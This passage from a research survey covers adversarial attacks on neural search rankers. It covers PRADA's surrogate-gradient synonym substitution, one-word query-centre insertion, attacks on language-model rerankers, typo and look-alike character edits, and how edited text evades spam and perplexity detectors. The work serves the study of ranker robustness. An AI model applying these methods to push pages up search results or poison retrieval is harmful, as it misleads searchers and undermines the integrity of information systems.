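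$$2a + b = 1.37, \qquad a + b \le 1$$

Between 37% and 68.5% of the ratings were 2s, depending on how the rest were split between 0s and 1s, so at least 31.5% fell short of complete consistency. The encoder gave PRADA's documents an average similarity of 95.2%, which clearly doesn't mean that 95.2% of them kept their meaning. The two figures can't be compared directly, because they use different scales and the encoder's average covers more documents.

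The labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.412 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their rating may also overstate how well meaning was preserved. Hauser and colleagues warn that people comparing two long texts tend to overlook details, and recommend showing them the passages that changed. PRADA changed about 15 words per document on average, which a reader could easily miss in a text of several hundred words.

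### Fact-checking claims

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared task that compared automatic scores with human judgments. Six teams altered texts to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. The automatic ranking multiplied three scores for each text: whether the classifier's output changed, character similarity, and similarity of meaning according to BLEURT, a neural network that rates how similar two texts are.

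For the human evaluation, the organisers drew 100 successful attacks from each team, all on fact-checking texts. They chose fact-checking because even a small change, such as a different name or year, can make a claim false. One participant and one organiser labelled each pair as keeping the meaning, changing it or making no sense, and a third person settled disagreements.

One team used BeamAttack, which gets its replacements from a masked language model and can also delete words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports its results. The annotators found that 7% of BeamAttack's samples kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Yet its fact-checking texts had an average BLEURT score of 0.84 out of 1 against the same classifier, the highest of the four attacks compared in the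 paper.

BeamAttack finds several edits that fool the classifier and submits the one with the highest BLEURT score. This favours edits that BLEURT overrates, which makes the score a less reliable measure of the finished text. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model caused many of the changes in meaning, since it can suggest antonyms, and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence of how substitution alone affects meaning.

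*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024), which describes the winning entry in the automatic ranking, shows how trying to make more attacks succeed can weaken the filters. The team doubled BERT-Attack's candidate list from 36 to 72 and lowered the threshold for accepting candidates. On propaganda texts, success against BERT rose from 69% to 80%, while the BLEURT score fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. In another part of the method, if replacing one word under the usual filter failed, the program dropped the filter and replaced more words. On its last attempt, it also allowed punctuation and digits as replacements.

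The automatic ranking could also place a team too low. One team that swapped letters for look-alike characters came last by the automatic score, but the annotators rated its texts highly for preserving meaning.

*CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 680 pairs across all teams, although the overview describes only 600. Of the 680, 318 (47%) kept the meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. Agreement between annotators was 0.52 (kappa). BeamAttack's 7% is low even within this task, and the task used texts in which almost any change of content matters.

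*PromptRobust* (2023) reported a much more favourable result for altered instructions to language models. In a small test, five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable for each type of edit, including word substitutions. The researchers had adjusted each attack's settings to preserve meaning, which probably explains part of the difference.

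### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same. Tran (2026) did so in *perturber*, a paper on a tool that alters prompts in 68 ways. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, compared 313 pairs of texts, three times each. It found the same meaning in:

- 100% of pairs with changes to formatting, such as extra spaces
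- 74% of pairs with word-level changes
- 15% of pairs in a control group, where the change was meant to alter the content

The control result shows that the judge did not approve everything. But the word-level group includes typos, split words and dropped function words as well as synonyms, so 74% is not the success rate for synonym substitution alone. The tool also does not select changes for their effect on a model. An attack tries many words and keeps those that move the score, and those words may well change the meaning more often.

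Tran did not compare the judge's answers with those of human readers, and at least one looks doubtful. The judge marked "What is the capital of France" as keeping its meaning in a version that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran quotes only the start of the new version, but it is hard to see how the two could mean the same thing.

In the same study, the cosine similarity between the texts' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts (1 would be perfect agreement in order). As in the human ratings by Hauser and colleagues, the score is somewhat informative but far from reliable enough to decide individual cases.

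Alkaeed and colleagues used a language model as one of several checks on reworded medical exam questions, where "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. They first used an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewording only if it and the original each followed from the other. A language model then judged the remaining versions, and a clinician audited them.

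An entailment test would catch an edit that cosine similarity easily misses. "Renewing a passport usually takes seven weeks" does not follow from "Renewing a passport usually takes six weeks", so the entailment model should reject the change. It might also reject changing "usually" to "often", because something that happens often need not happen usually, though a human reader would probably accept the edit. For a long document, researchers would have to decide which passages to compare, since one false detail could still go undetected among hundreds of unchanged words.

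### From reviews to search results

These results may not fully apply to rankers. An attack on a film-review classifier searches for words that make a positive review seem negative, or the reverse, and such words often have the same effect on a human reader. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the classifier reasonably switched from negative to positive. An attack on a ranker doesn't need to reverse an opinion, so it may distort meaning less in this way.

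Substituting words that bring a page closer to the query raises its score, but some of these substitutions change what the page is about, as when "licence" becomes "passport". It is unclear how often this happens with real attacks. The most direct evidence is PRADA's average of 1.37, but it comes from three labellers and does not distinguish a shift towards the query from any other loss of meaning.

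Text length also matters. Participants in the largest survey read at most 50 words, which is close to the length of an average MS MARCO passage but much shorter than a full web page. A single wrong word is easier to notice in a short text than in a long document, where many small errors can go unnoticed and may still mislead readers.

None of these word-substitution studies asked people whether the edited text was as relevant to a query as before. The closest measure is the sentiment label in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, since a text's sentiment label, like its relevance grade, can stay the same when its meaning changes. Goren and colleagues measured relevance before and after editing in 2020, but their program replaced whole sentences. A language model could grade relevance on a larger scale, as Pinterest's search team has done for its own results. Its grades would need to be checked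 against those of human assessors, because substitutions that distort the ranker's scores may also distort the grades of a neural model that processes the query and page together.

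## Synonym substitution against rankers

Wu and colleagues introduced PRADA in a 2022 preprint and tested it further in a 2023 journal article. It is still the usual baseline for synonym attacks on rankers. PRADA assumes the attacker sees only the ranked list. Ranks are whole numbers, so they have no gradient to show which word to change. PRADA therefore trains a surrogate ranker, uses its gradients to propose synonyms, and tests each proposal on the real ranker.

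### Training the surrogate

The attacker first submits a large set of queries *Q_C* to the target ranker and records the 100 results for each. The top *k* results then count as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. This borrows from pseudo-relevance feedback, an old search technique that assumes the top results are relevant without asking anyone. The surrogate starts as ordinary BERT and learns to minimise

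$$L_s = \frac{1}{|Q_C|} \sum_{q \in Q_C} \max\big\{0,\; \beta - [\,f_s(q, d^{+}) - f_s(q, d^{-})\,]\big\}$$

Here *f_s* is the surrogate's score, *d⁺* is a document from the top *k* for query *q*, and *d⁻* is one from the rest of the list. This pairwise hinge loss is zero once the relevant document outscores the irrelevant one by the margin *β*, usually 1, and otherwise grows linearly with the shortfall. Wu and colleagues set *k* to 1 because most MS MARCO queries have one relevant document. The surrogate is therefore trained to rank the first document above the other 99 but not to order those 99, although all of PRADA's targets come from ranks 11 to 100.

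The journal article compares the two models by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank for the first relevant result in the top ten. On documents, the surrogate scored 0.347 and the target ranker 0.381. On passages, they scored 0.331 and 0.344. Wu and colleagues conclude that the surrogate imitates the target well enough, but two rankers can score equally on this measure and still order the remaining candidates quite differently.

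A white-box run, in which Wu and colleagues used the target ranker's own gradients, is better evidence. Success rose only from 96.7% to 96.8% on documents and from 91.4% to 94.4% on passages. The share of words changed also rose, from 7.8% to 10.2% on passages. The attacker loses little by relying on a surrogate, at least when both models are versions of BERT.

### Choosing the words

To calculate a gradient, PRADA needs a smooth quantity that stands in for rank. It uses a second hinge loss, which compares the target document *d* with every other document *d′* in the list *L*:

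$$L_{RA} = \sum_{d' \in L \setminus d} \max\big(0,\; \beta - f_s(q,d) + f_s(q,d')\big)$$

Suppose the surrogate gives the scores in the invented passport list: 0.50 for the passage and 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.62 and 0.31 for its competitors. With *β* = 1, the five terms are 1.45, 1.41, 1.38, 1.12 and 0.81, so the loss is 6.17. If the passage's score rises by 0.01, each term falls by 0.01, so the loss falls by 0.05.

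The importance of the *i*-th token is the squared length of the gradient at its embedding:

$$I_i = \left\| \frac{\partial L_{RA}}{\partial e_i} \right\|_2^2$$

PRADA selects the 50 most important tokens in a document, or 20 in a passage. The competitors have less influence on this choice than the formula suggests. Their scores don't depend on the target's words, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{RA}}{\partial e_i} = -A\, \frac{\partial f_s(q,d)}{\partial e_i}$$

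where *A* is the number of competitors that the target does not yet beat by the margin. *A* is the same for every token, so as long as any such competitor remains, PRADA selects exactly the tokens that it would select from the gradient of the score alone.

### Shifting the embeddings

PRADA next works out where the selected embeddings would have to move to lower the loss. It uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image classifiers, and takes three steps of the form

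$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

where *e* stands for the selected embeddings together, *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and *α* for a constant that Wu and colleagues set to 45. By the usual approximation for small shifts, each step lowers the loss by *α*. With 99 competitors still to beat, that would mean a rise of about 0.45 in the target's score. The standard method also keeps the result within a fixed distance of the starting point. Wu and colleagues removed this limit because it weakened the attack, so the shifted embeddings can end up far from any real word.

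### Replacing the words

The last step turns these shifted embeddings back into text. For each selected token, starting with the most important, PRADA does the following:

1. It finds the whole word to which the token belongs and looks up synonyms among the counter-fitted vectors, with a minimum cosine of 0.5.
2. It takes each synonym's embedding from the surrogate, averaging the pieces if the tokenizer splits the word.
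3. It picks the synonym whose embedding has the highest cosine with the shifted one.
4. It submits the edited document to the target ranker and keeps the replacement only if the rank improves.

The paper's pseudocode differs at the third point, comparing each synonym with the counter-fitted vector of the original word. This is probably a mistake, because the shift would then have no effect, and the cosine between a 300-entry counter-fitted vector and a 768-entry BERT embedding is undefined. The pseudocode also does not check the document-level similarity threshold in the attack's formal definition, so only the word-level minimum of 0.5 limits changes in meaning.

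Wu and colleagues print part of one result. The query is "government does do", and the target is a page from a question-and-answer site about Japan's government. PRADA moved it from rank 60 to 35. The excerpt shows eight changes:

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Different word, similar meaning | "today" to "currently", "useful" to "helpful" |
| Different form of the same word | "answered" to "answer", "constitutional" to "constitution", "have" to "has", "type" to "types", "canada" to "canadian" |
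| Different pronoun | "it" to "he" |

Only two of the eight substitutions are synonyms in the ordinary sense. Most of the others break the grammar, as expected from vectors that place different forms of a word close together. None adds a query word, so a better exact match can't explain the part of the promotion that came from these edits.

### What each step contributes

Wu and colleagues removed parts of PRADA to see how much each one mattered. The table gives the share of targets that rose.

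| Version | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRADA | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Words chosen at random | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Embeddings shifted at random | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| No synonym step | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| No synonym step, embeddings shifted at random | 5.8% | 10.6% |

Removing the synonym step from PRADA reduces success the most, from 96.7% to 39.6% on documents. This version replaces each selected word with the word nearest to the shifted embedding, whether or not it is a synonym, but it also makes all the replacements without testing any of them. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, though the lack of testing is probably responsible for much of the drop. This version also changed only 4.5% of the words in documents, whereas replacing 50 words changed 13.0% in the simpler attacks, perhaps because the word nearest to a shifted embedding was often the original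 word.

The gradients matter much more when the attacker can't test each synonym. Shifting the embeddings along the gradient instead of at random raises the success rate from 5.8% to 39.6% without the synonym step, but by only two percentage points with it. An attacker using PRADA could therefore choose synonyms almost at random and succeed nearly as often, provided they could test each one.

A simple calculation shows why testing is so powerful. If each replacement independently has a chance *p* of improving the rank, the chance that at least one of *n* replacements does so is

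$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.1, the chance of keeping at least one replacement, which is enough for a success, is 88% for 20 tests and 99.5% for 50. Real replacements aren't independent, and some documents are much harder to move in the ranking than others. Still, PRADA kept just under a third of the replacements its limits allowed, so a typical replacement's chance of being kept was well above 0.1.

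Wu and colleagues also attacked two older neural rankers, Conv-KNRM and Duet, while keeping BERT as the surrogate. The success rates on documents were 96.1% and 95.7%, with about 3% of the words changed. They suggest that attacks built on one model transfer to another, but add that testing on the target is important. Because random shifts worked almost as well as gradient-based ones against BERT, we can infer little from these results about whether the surrogate's gradients suited the other two rankers.

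### PRADA against simpler attacks

For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran ten simpler attacks that replaced 50 words per document or 20 per passage. Eight chose the words by a fixed rule, then replaced each with a random word or with its nearest neighbour among GloVe vectors. Two of the rules were tf-idf, which favours words frequent in the document and rare elsewhere, and TextRank, which scores words by their links to others in the text. The other two attacks were traditional spam techniques. One repeated query terms, and the other pasted in text from higher-ranked documents.

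| Attack | Documents that rose | Words changed | Passages that rose | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| Repeated query terms | 93.1% | 12.8% | 99.5% | 24.0% |
| Text from higher-ranked documents | 70.9% | 12.9% | 59.9% | 24.3% |
| First words, random | 65.9% | 13.0% | 9.3% | 24.5% |
| First words, nearest | 41.9% | 13.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Last words, random | 10.7% | 13.0% | 20.7% | 24.5% |
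| Last words, nearest | 8.2% | 13.0% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Highest tf-idf, random | 48.1% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 24.5% |
| Highest tf-idf, nearest | 43.8% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 24.5% |
| TextRank, random | 55.4% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| TextRank, nearest | 37.5% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 24.5% |

On passages, repeating query terms beats PRADA by 99.5% to 91.4%, but it changes about three times as many words, and about 24% of the words in the resulting passages are query words. Wu and colleagues explain that passages contain few important words for PRADA to replace, whereas each added query word gives the ranker another exact match. On documents, PRADA did better at every limit they tried between 10 and 60 tokens.

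The comparison favours PRADA in one respect, because none of the simpler attacks checks whether its edits improve the ranking. A fairer baseline would replace words at random but keep only the changes that helped. The paper's closest equivalent is PRADA with randomly chosen words, which reached 86.1% on documents and 87.1% on passages.

On documents, replacing words with random ones promoted the target more often than replacing them with nearest neighbours under all four rules, and putting 50 random words at the start raised 65.9% of documents. On passages, nearest neighbours did better under all four rules, and no version exceeded 23%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Because random words raised documents so often, a rise in rank on long documents is weak evidence that an edit was well chosen.

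Pages stuffed with repeated query terms are much easier to detect than pages edited by PRADA. Wu and colleagues ran a spam detector on both at seven thresholds. It flagged 81.0% to 99.4% of the stuffed pages but only 7.1% to 19.2% of PRADA's, as expected of a detector that looks for added query terms.

A detector that measures fluency might do better. *VerTox*, a 2026 paper on poisoning search collections, warns that repeated substitution damages grammar and makes the text vulnerable to filters based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. When Bigdeli and colleagues reran PRADA on passages, perplexity rose from 45.1 to 118.4, and a grammar checker found 8.5 problems per text instead of 2.2. Wu and colleagues' labellers noticed only a small loss of grammar, but they read longer documents in which PRADA had changed a smaller share of the words.

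### The one-word attacks

Karmakar and colleagues asked how far an attacker can get with a single word. Their attacks all use the query center, which they find by averaging the vectors of the query's *k* words and taking the vocabulary word closest to the average:

$$\mathbf{v}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{v}(q_i), \qquad q_{\text{center}} = \arg\max_{w} \cos\big(\mathbf{v}(w), \mathbf{v}(q)\big)$$

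The vectors are the counter-fitted ones that PRADA uses for synonyms. A word outside the query can become the center. Suppose the vectors for "passport", "renewal" and "time" have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each then has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with their average. Another word whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.4 with each of the three has a cosine of 0.4 × √3, or about 0.69, with the average, so it is closer to the average than any of the query words. The method can therefore select a word that is loosely related to the whole query over one that closely matches part of it.

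There are three variants:

- **Start insertion** puts the center in front of the passage.
- **Similarity substitution** finds the word in the passage closest to the center, other than the center itself, and replaces it with the center.
- **Gradient-guided insertion** uses PRADA's importance formula to find 20 promising positions, tries the center at each, and keeps the version with the highest score.

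Only the second is a word-substitution attack. The first two need no access to the ranker, while the third needs its gradients and scores.

Karmakar and colleagues tested the attacks on passages for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries, using a ranker based on BERT and monoT5, which is based on T5. They also ran PRADA with full access to both rankers. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of places gained in brackets.

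| Attack | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start insertion | 56.6% (8.2) | 44.2% (4.2) | 57.5% (9.2) | 50.2% (5.6) |
| Similarity substitution | 38.1% (4.6) | 30.9% (2.1) | 53.8% (7.5) | 45.5% (4.3) |
| Gradient-guided insertion | 91.0% (13.0) | 87.1% (9.5) | 65.2% (11.8) | 59.5% (8.0) |
| PRADA, white-box | 96.7% (17.8) | 97.7% (20.1) | 69.8% (11.6) | 59.6% (7.4) |

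In the paper's experiments, substituting a single word succeeded in 31% to 54% of cases and was the weakest attack in every column. The success rate of up to 91% in the abstract is for gradient-guided insertion on one ranker and one set of queries.

The gradient-guided variant also gets more attempts, because it chooses the best of 20 versions while the other two variants produce only one each. Some of its lead must come from the extra attempts and not from the gradients. The paper doesn't include a variant that tries 20 random positions, which would show how much.

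Similarity substitution may also remove a query word from the passage. If a passage contains two query words and one of them is the center, the word closest to the center could well be the other query word. The attack would then replace that exact match with a second copy of the center. Inserting the center removes nothing, which may partly explain why start insertion did better.

Against monoT5, the gradient-guided insertion gained slightly more places than PRADA with far fewer changes. This is the paper's strongest result, because it shows that PRADA's extra word changes helped little against that ranker. They did help against BERT, especially on the 2020 queries, where PRADA gained about twice as many places as the insertion.

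Karmakar and colleagues report 96.7% for PRADA against BERT on the 2019 queries, which matches Wu and colleagues' figure for documents only by coincidence. Karmakar and colleagues attacked passages and used other rankers. In their tests, PRADA had full access and changed up to 13.8% of the words.

### Why near-synonyms change the score

Near-synonyms have different embeddings, so swapping them generally shifts the score. Wang and colleagues estimate the shift for any pair of tokens by taking the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the tokens' embeddings. This is zero only if the embeddings are identical or their difference is at right angles to the gradient. But the effect of an arbitrary swap is usually small. In 768 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has about 1/28 of the effect of an equally long shift along the gradient.

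PRADA's synonyms also needn't be close together in the ranker's own embeddings. The attack measures closeness with counter-fitted vectors, which the ranker doesn't use. Even in those vectors its threshold is loose, since two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart, as far from each other as each is from zero. A rarer synonym may also split into several tokens, which changes the input more than a one-for-one swap would.

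Small effects from individual synonyms can explain the high success rates, because the candidates' scores are often close together and the attacker keeps only the changes that help. The near-equal results for random and gradient-guided shifts fit this explanation. So do the modest gains in the rerun by Bigdeli and colleagues, where PRADA raised most of the passages that started at ranks 51 to 100 but brought hardly any into the top ten.

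Another possible explanation is that successful synonyms bring the document closer to the query. Wang and colleagues found that about half of the tokens their attack chose for promotion were query words. But moving words closer to the query does not reliably raise the score, since similarity substitution does this and failed to improve the rank in about half or more of the cases.

The other half of the tokens found by Wang and colleagues suggest that the ranker has preferences that have little to do with the query. They searched BERT's whole vocabulary for tokens that would promote or demote documents for all queries at once. The five tokens that promoted documents most included "earthquakes", "childbirth" and "Wikipedia". The word "acceptable" lowered scores for many unrelated queries, whether the attack put it at the start or at the most sensitive positions. Adding the five most frequent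 demoting tokens to top-ranked web documents pushed them down 83 places on average.

Wang and colleagues found that the promoting words were neither common in the collection nor associated with relevant documents in the training data. They considered biases from BERT's original training and from the search data but left the cause open. If a ranker favours some words regardless of the query, it could easily treat synonyms such as "acceptable" and "suitable" differently. This is an inference, because the attack wasn't limited to synonyms and the study didn't compare pairs of words with the same meaning.

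The attacks described here mainly show the most favourable cases a search can find. A cleaner experiment would measure how sensitive a ranker is to wording in general by taking substitutions that human readers had already approved, applying them to many documents without selecting for rank, and recording every change in score.

### Rerankers built on large language models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and models of similar size. Researchers have hardly tested synonym substitution on rerankers built on large language models, which Karmakar and colleagues leave to future work. *RefineRAG*, an April 2026 paper on attacking systems that retrieve documents for a language model, still describes lexical substitution in retrieval ranking as underexplored.

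Bigdeli and colleagues ran the closest test. They used PRADA to attack MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, by editing passages it had ranked 51 to 100, then gave the edited passages to four other rankers. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of edited passages found in the top ten across the three query sets.

| Ranker | Rose, MS MARCO | Rose, TREC 2019 | Rose, TREC 2020 | In the top 10 |
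|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, attacked directly | 59.8% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 1.2–1.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa, a cross-encoder | 61.1% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 1.9–3.4% |
| ELECTRA, a cross-encoder | 42.3% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 2.0–2.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, a dense model | 55.7% | 56.9% | 56.2% | 1.8–3.4% |
| RankZephyr, a language model | 25.4% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 0.3–0.9% |

The researchers chose the passages by their rank in MiniLM's list, so some of those in the other rankers' top ten after the edit may already have been there before it.

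PRADA's edits seem almost useless against RankZephyr, and the average passage fell by nearly two places on each set of queries. Bigdeli and colleagues see RankZephyr's results across all the attacks as a sign that language-model rerankers are more robust. That may be true, but the synonym test is indirect because PRADA kept the replacements that worked on MiniLM. The ablation showed that this selection produces most of the attack's effect, so an attacker who could test replacements on RankZephyr would probably do better. But inserted sentences did work against RankZephyr, raising the rank of up to 91% of the passages.

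The dense model, Qwen3-Embedding, also comes from a family of language models, and more than half of the passages rose in its rankings. The type of ranker may therefore matter as much as the language model inside it. RankZephyr compares 20 passages at a time, while the other rankers score each passage separately.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a language-model reranker directly. They trained the reranker from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters, and edited passages that TREC assessors had graded irrelevant. In one attack, a masked language model proposed replacement words that fit the context. The attack scored 256 versions of the passage at each step, kept the best 16 and continued for up to 512 steps. It counted as successful only if the irrelevant passage reached first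 place among about 100 candidates.

The first attack met this goal for 93.8% of the passages, after 87.6 steps on average. A variant that used the reranker's gradients met it for 97.9%, after an average of 61.8 steps. A dense retriever based on BERT was easier to attack than the reranker. The first attack always succeeded against it, after 33.9 steps on average, even though the passage had to rank first in the entire collection of 8.8 million.

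These results show that word replacement can control the score of a reranker built on a language model, but not that synonym substitution can, because the attack has no synonym list, no similarity threshold and no practical limit on the number of changes. An average MS MARCO passage has 58 words, so 88 steps are enough to replace every word, and some of them twice. At 256 versions per step, the search takes about 22,000 runs of the reranker for each passage. Tamber and colleagues chose such a large limit because smaller ones made the models look misleadingly robust. An attacker limited to PRADA's 20 words and 20 tests would have a much harder task.

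*Illusions of Relevance*, a 2025 study of retrievers, rerankers and language models that judge relevance, inserts sentences, whole queries or keywords into passages without replacing any words. No published study appears to have both tested a small-budget synonym attack directly on a large language-model reranker and asked people whether the edited text kept its meaning.

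## Typos and look-alike characters

An attacker can change a word's spelling so that it still looks or sounds like the original, such as "pasport" for "passport". Liu and colleagues count these character-level edits among the attacks that RobustMask should withstand.

The table shows the main kinds. The first five come from *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2021), which used programs to imitate common typing errors. The last two come from *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), a study of how search engines handle unusual character codes.

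| Kind of edit | Example | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | passpokrt | a typo |
| Missing letter | pasport | a typo |
| Wrong letter | passmort | a typo |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | passprot | a typo |
| Neighbouring key | passpirt | a typo |
| Look-alike letter | "passport" with a Cyrillic letter in place of the "a" | "passport" |
| Invisible character | "passport" with a character of no width inside it | "passport" |

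Some typos produce real words, as when "typo" becomes "type" in one of Zhuang and Zuccon's examples. In the passport passage, one wrong letter turns "fast" into "last". On a page that gives the waiting time in digits, one wrong key turns 6 weeks into 7. Such an edit changes only one character but can change the meaning as much as any word substitution.

Each altered word adds one to the Hamming distance, however many of its letters change. If an attacker put a look-alike letter in each of the 20 words of the passport passage, the distance would be 20, although the page would look unchanged. Adding an ordinary space inside "passport" would split the word in two and leave the distance undefined, as inserting a word does.

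A word also has far more misspellings than synonyms. For a word of *n* letters in which no two neighbours are alike, the number of versions one slip away is

$$\underbrace{25(n+1)+1}_{\text{extra letter}} + \underbrace{25n}_{\text{wrong letter}} + \underbrace{n}_{\text{missing letter}} + \underbrace{n-1}_{\text{swap}} = 52n + 25$$

A five-letter word has 285 possible single typos. A passage of 58 such words therefore has 16,530 versions with one typo, compared with 1,160 versions with one word replaced by a synonym if every word has 20 synonyms.

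### From one letter to several tokens

BERT's tokenizer takes the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. "Passport" is common enough to have its own entry, but the misspelling "pasport" has none and is probably split into "pas" and "port". The network then receives two embeddings instead of the one it learned for "passport", and every later token moves one position to the right.

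The damage depends on where the typo falls. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) gives the example of "information", which is a single token, and "infromation", which becomes "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". An extra letter at the end can do less harm. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) points out that "robustnessd" keeps the two pieces of "robustness", "robust" and "ness", and adds a "d".

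Zhuang and Zuccon put one typo into each of 6,975 MS MARCO queries and compared the tokens before and after. Two or three tokens differed in about 77% of the queries, and at least one differed in every query. The more tokens differed, the further the query's vector moved and the worse the search results became.

These queries averaged only seven tokens, so a typo that affects two or three tokens changes 29% to 43% of the input. In a 58-word passage, the same typo would affect at most about 5% of the tokens. A single typo should therefore usually matter much less in a document than in a query, unless it changes a word the match depends on.

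### Misspelled queries

Most research on typos in search is about queries, because people type them quickly. These studies don't involve attacks, but they show how sensitive rankers are to spelling. In 2021, Zhuang and Zuccon put one typo into each MS MARCO query and measured the mean reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage in the top ten.

| Model | Correct queries | Queries with a typo | Change |
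|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | −35.8% |
| Dense retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | −52.3% |
| Dense retriever, trained with typos | 0.300 | 0.219 | −27.0% |
| BERT re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | −34.0% |
| BERT re-ranker, trained with typos | 0.374 | 0.289 | −22.7% |

Zhuang and Zuccon found that misspelled queries reduced the effectiveness of an ordinary BERT-based dense retriever more than that of BM25, which needs exact matches. They had thought that BERT might cope well because its tokenizer can represent any word in pieces. Training on a mixture of correct and misspelled queries roughly halved the dense retriever's drop in effectiveness without noticeably affecting its results for correct queries.

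The re-ranker's 34.0% drop overstates its own sensitivity to typos, because it could only reorder the passages that the dense retriever had found. With typos, the share of relevant passages in the retriever's top 1,000 fell from 94.0% to 71.2%. If the missing passages were typical, their absence alone would lower the re-ranker's score by about 24%, and its own errors would lower the remaining score by only about 13%. This is a rough estimate, since the same typos probably affect both models.

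Typos in some words do much more harm than typos in others. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas misspelled each word of a query with a probability of 20%. Their dense retriever scored 28.1 out of 100 on correctly spelled queries and 15.1 when any word could be misspelled. It scored 11.8 when they left common words such as "the" unchanged, and 10.5 when they misspelled only words that the query shared with the relevant passage. The losses were also larger when the misspelled words were rare in the training data.

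The 2022 study by Zhuang and Zuccon tried to remove the cause. CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT, builds one embedding for each word from its letters, so "pasport" stays in one piece. This alone helped little, raising the result for misspelled queries from 0.136 to 0.159. The team then added a training method called self-teaching, which minimises

$$-\log P(p^{+}|q) \;+\; \sum_{p} P(p|q') \log \frac{P(p|q')}{P(p|q)}$$

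Here *q* is the correct query, *q′* is its misspelled version, *p⁺* is the relevant passage, and *P* is the model's scores for the candidate passages, converted to shares that add up to 1. The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second is zero when the misspelled query gives every passage the same share as the correct query does. Together, the two changes raised the result for misspelled queries to 0.263, compared with 0.325 for correct queries.

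Newer models are still sensitive to writing errors. In *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026), a study of product search, these errors clearly worsened the results of Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a reranker built on a large language model. Losses were relatively large for BM25 and smallest for a hybrid system that combines several ways of matching text. *TeleEmbedBench* (2026), which covers telecommunications documents, found that embedding models based on language models were more robust than smaller ones. The score of its Qwen3 embedding model fell only from 0.640 to 0.601, although the queries were incomplete as well as noisy.

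Researchers have paid less attention to misspelled documents. *SAGE* (2025), a test of embedding models, alters documents in ways that include character-level noise. It measures how much of the overall search quality remains, so it doesn't show whether any particular document ranked higher because of its errors.

### Typos that raise a document's rank

A typo in a word that matches the query usually works against the page's author. If "passport" were misspelled as "pasport", the passport passage would not get past a BM25 first stage. Typos are therefore better suited to demoting documents, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate attack from promoting them.

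An attacker could still raise their own page's rank by adding typos to other pages. In the invented list of six, the passport passage is fifth with a score of 0.50. It would enter the top three if typos pushed the pages scoring 0.88 and 0.62 below it. But the attacker would need permission to edit those pages, as on a shared wiki, and the usual threat model allows changes to only one page.

Attackers can raise their own page's rank by misspelling a word only if they find one of the unusual typos that help. Such a typo might break up a word that had been lowering the score, as "acceptable" did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, or produce fragments that the ranker happens to score highly. The query studies suggest that random typos seldom help. In the 2021 study by Zhuang and Zuccon, the first relevant passage moved up for only about 300 of 6,980 queries, generally when the typo was in an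 unimportant word.

But an attacker can make up for a low success rate by testing each edit, as PRADA does with synonyms. If 4% of typos improved a document's rank, independently of one another, an attacker would have a 56% chance of finding at least one that works in 20 tests and an 87% chance in 50. The 4% is loosely based on the query result, and nobody has shown that it applies to documents.

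Few studies measure how much character edits alone can raise a document's rank. In their paper on the multi-granular attack, Liu and colleagues describe such edits as "underutilized" in search research. They left character edits out of their own attack because these tend to be ungrammatical and easy to defend against. The RobustMask paper claims protection against character-level attacks, and Liu and colleagues call PRADA a representative attack on both words and characters. But PRADA, as Wu and colleagues published it, replaces whole words with synonyms, so its results provide little evidence about typos.

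The closest evidence comes from language models that grade scientific papers. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked four models to score papers on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, and then edited the papers to raise the total score. They looked for edits in passages whose wording also appeared in the model's review. One of their attacks, DeepWordBug, adds, deletes, replaces or swaps characters.

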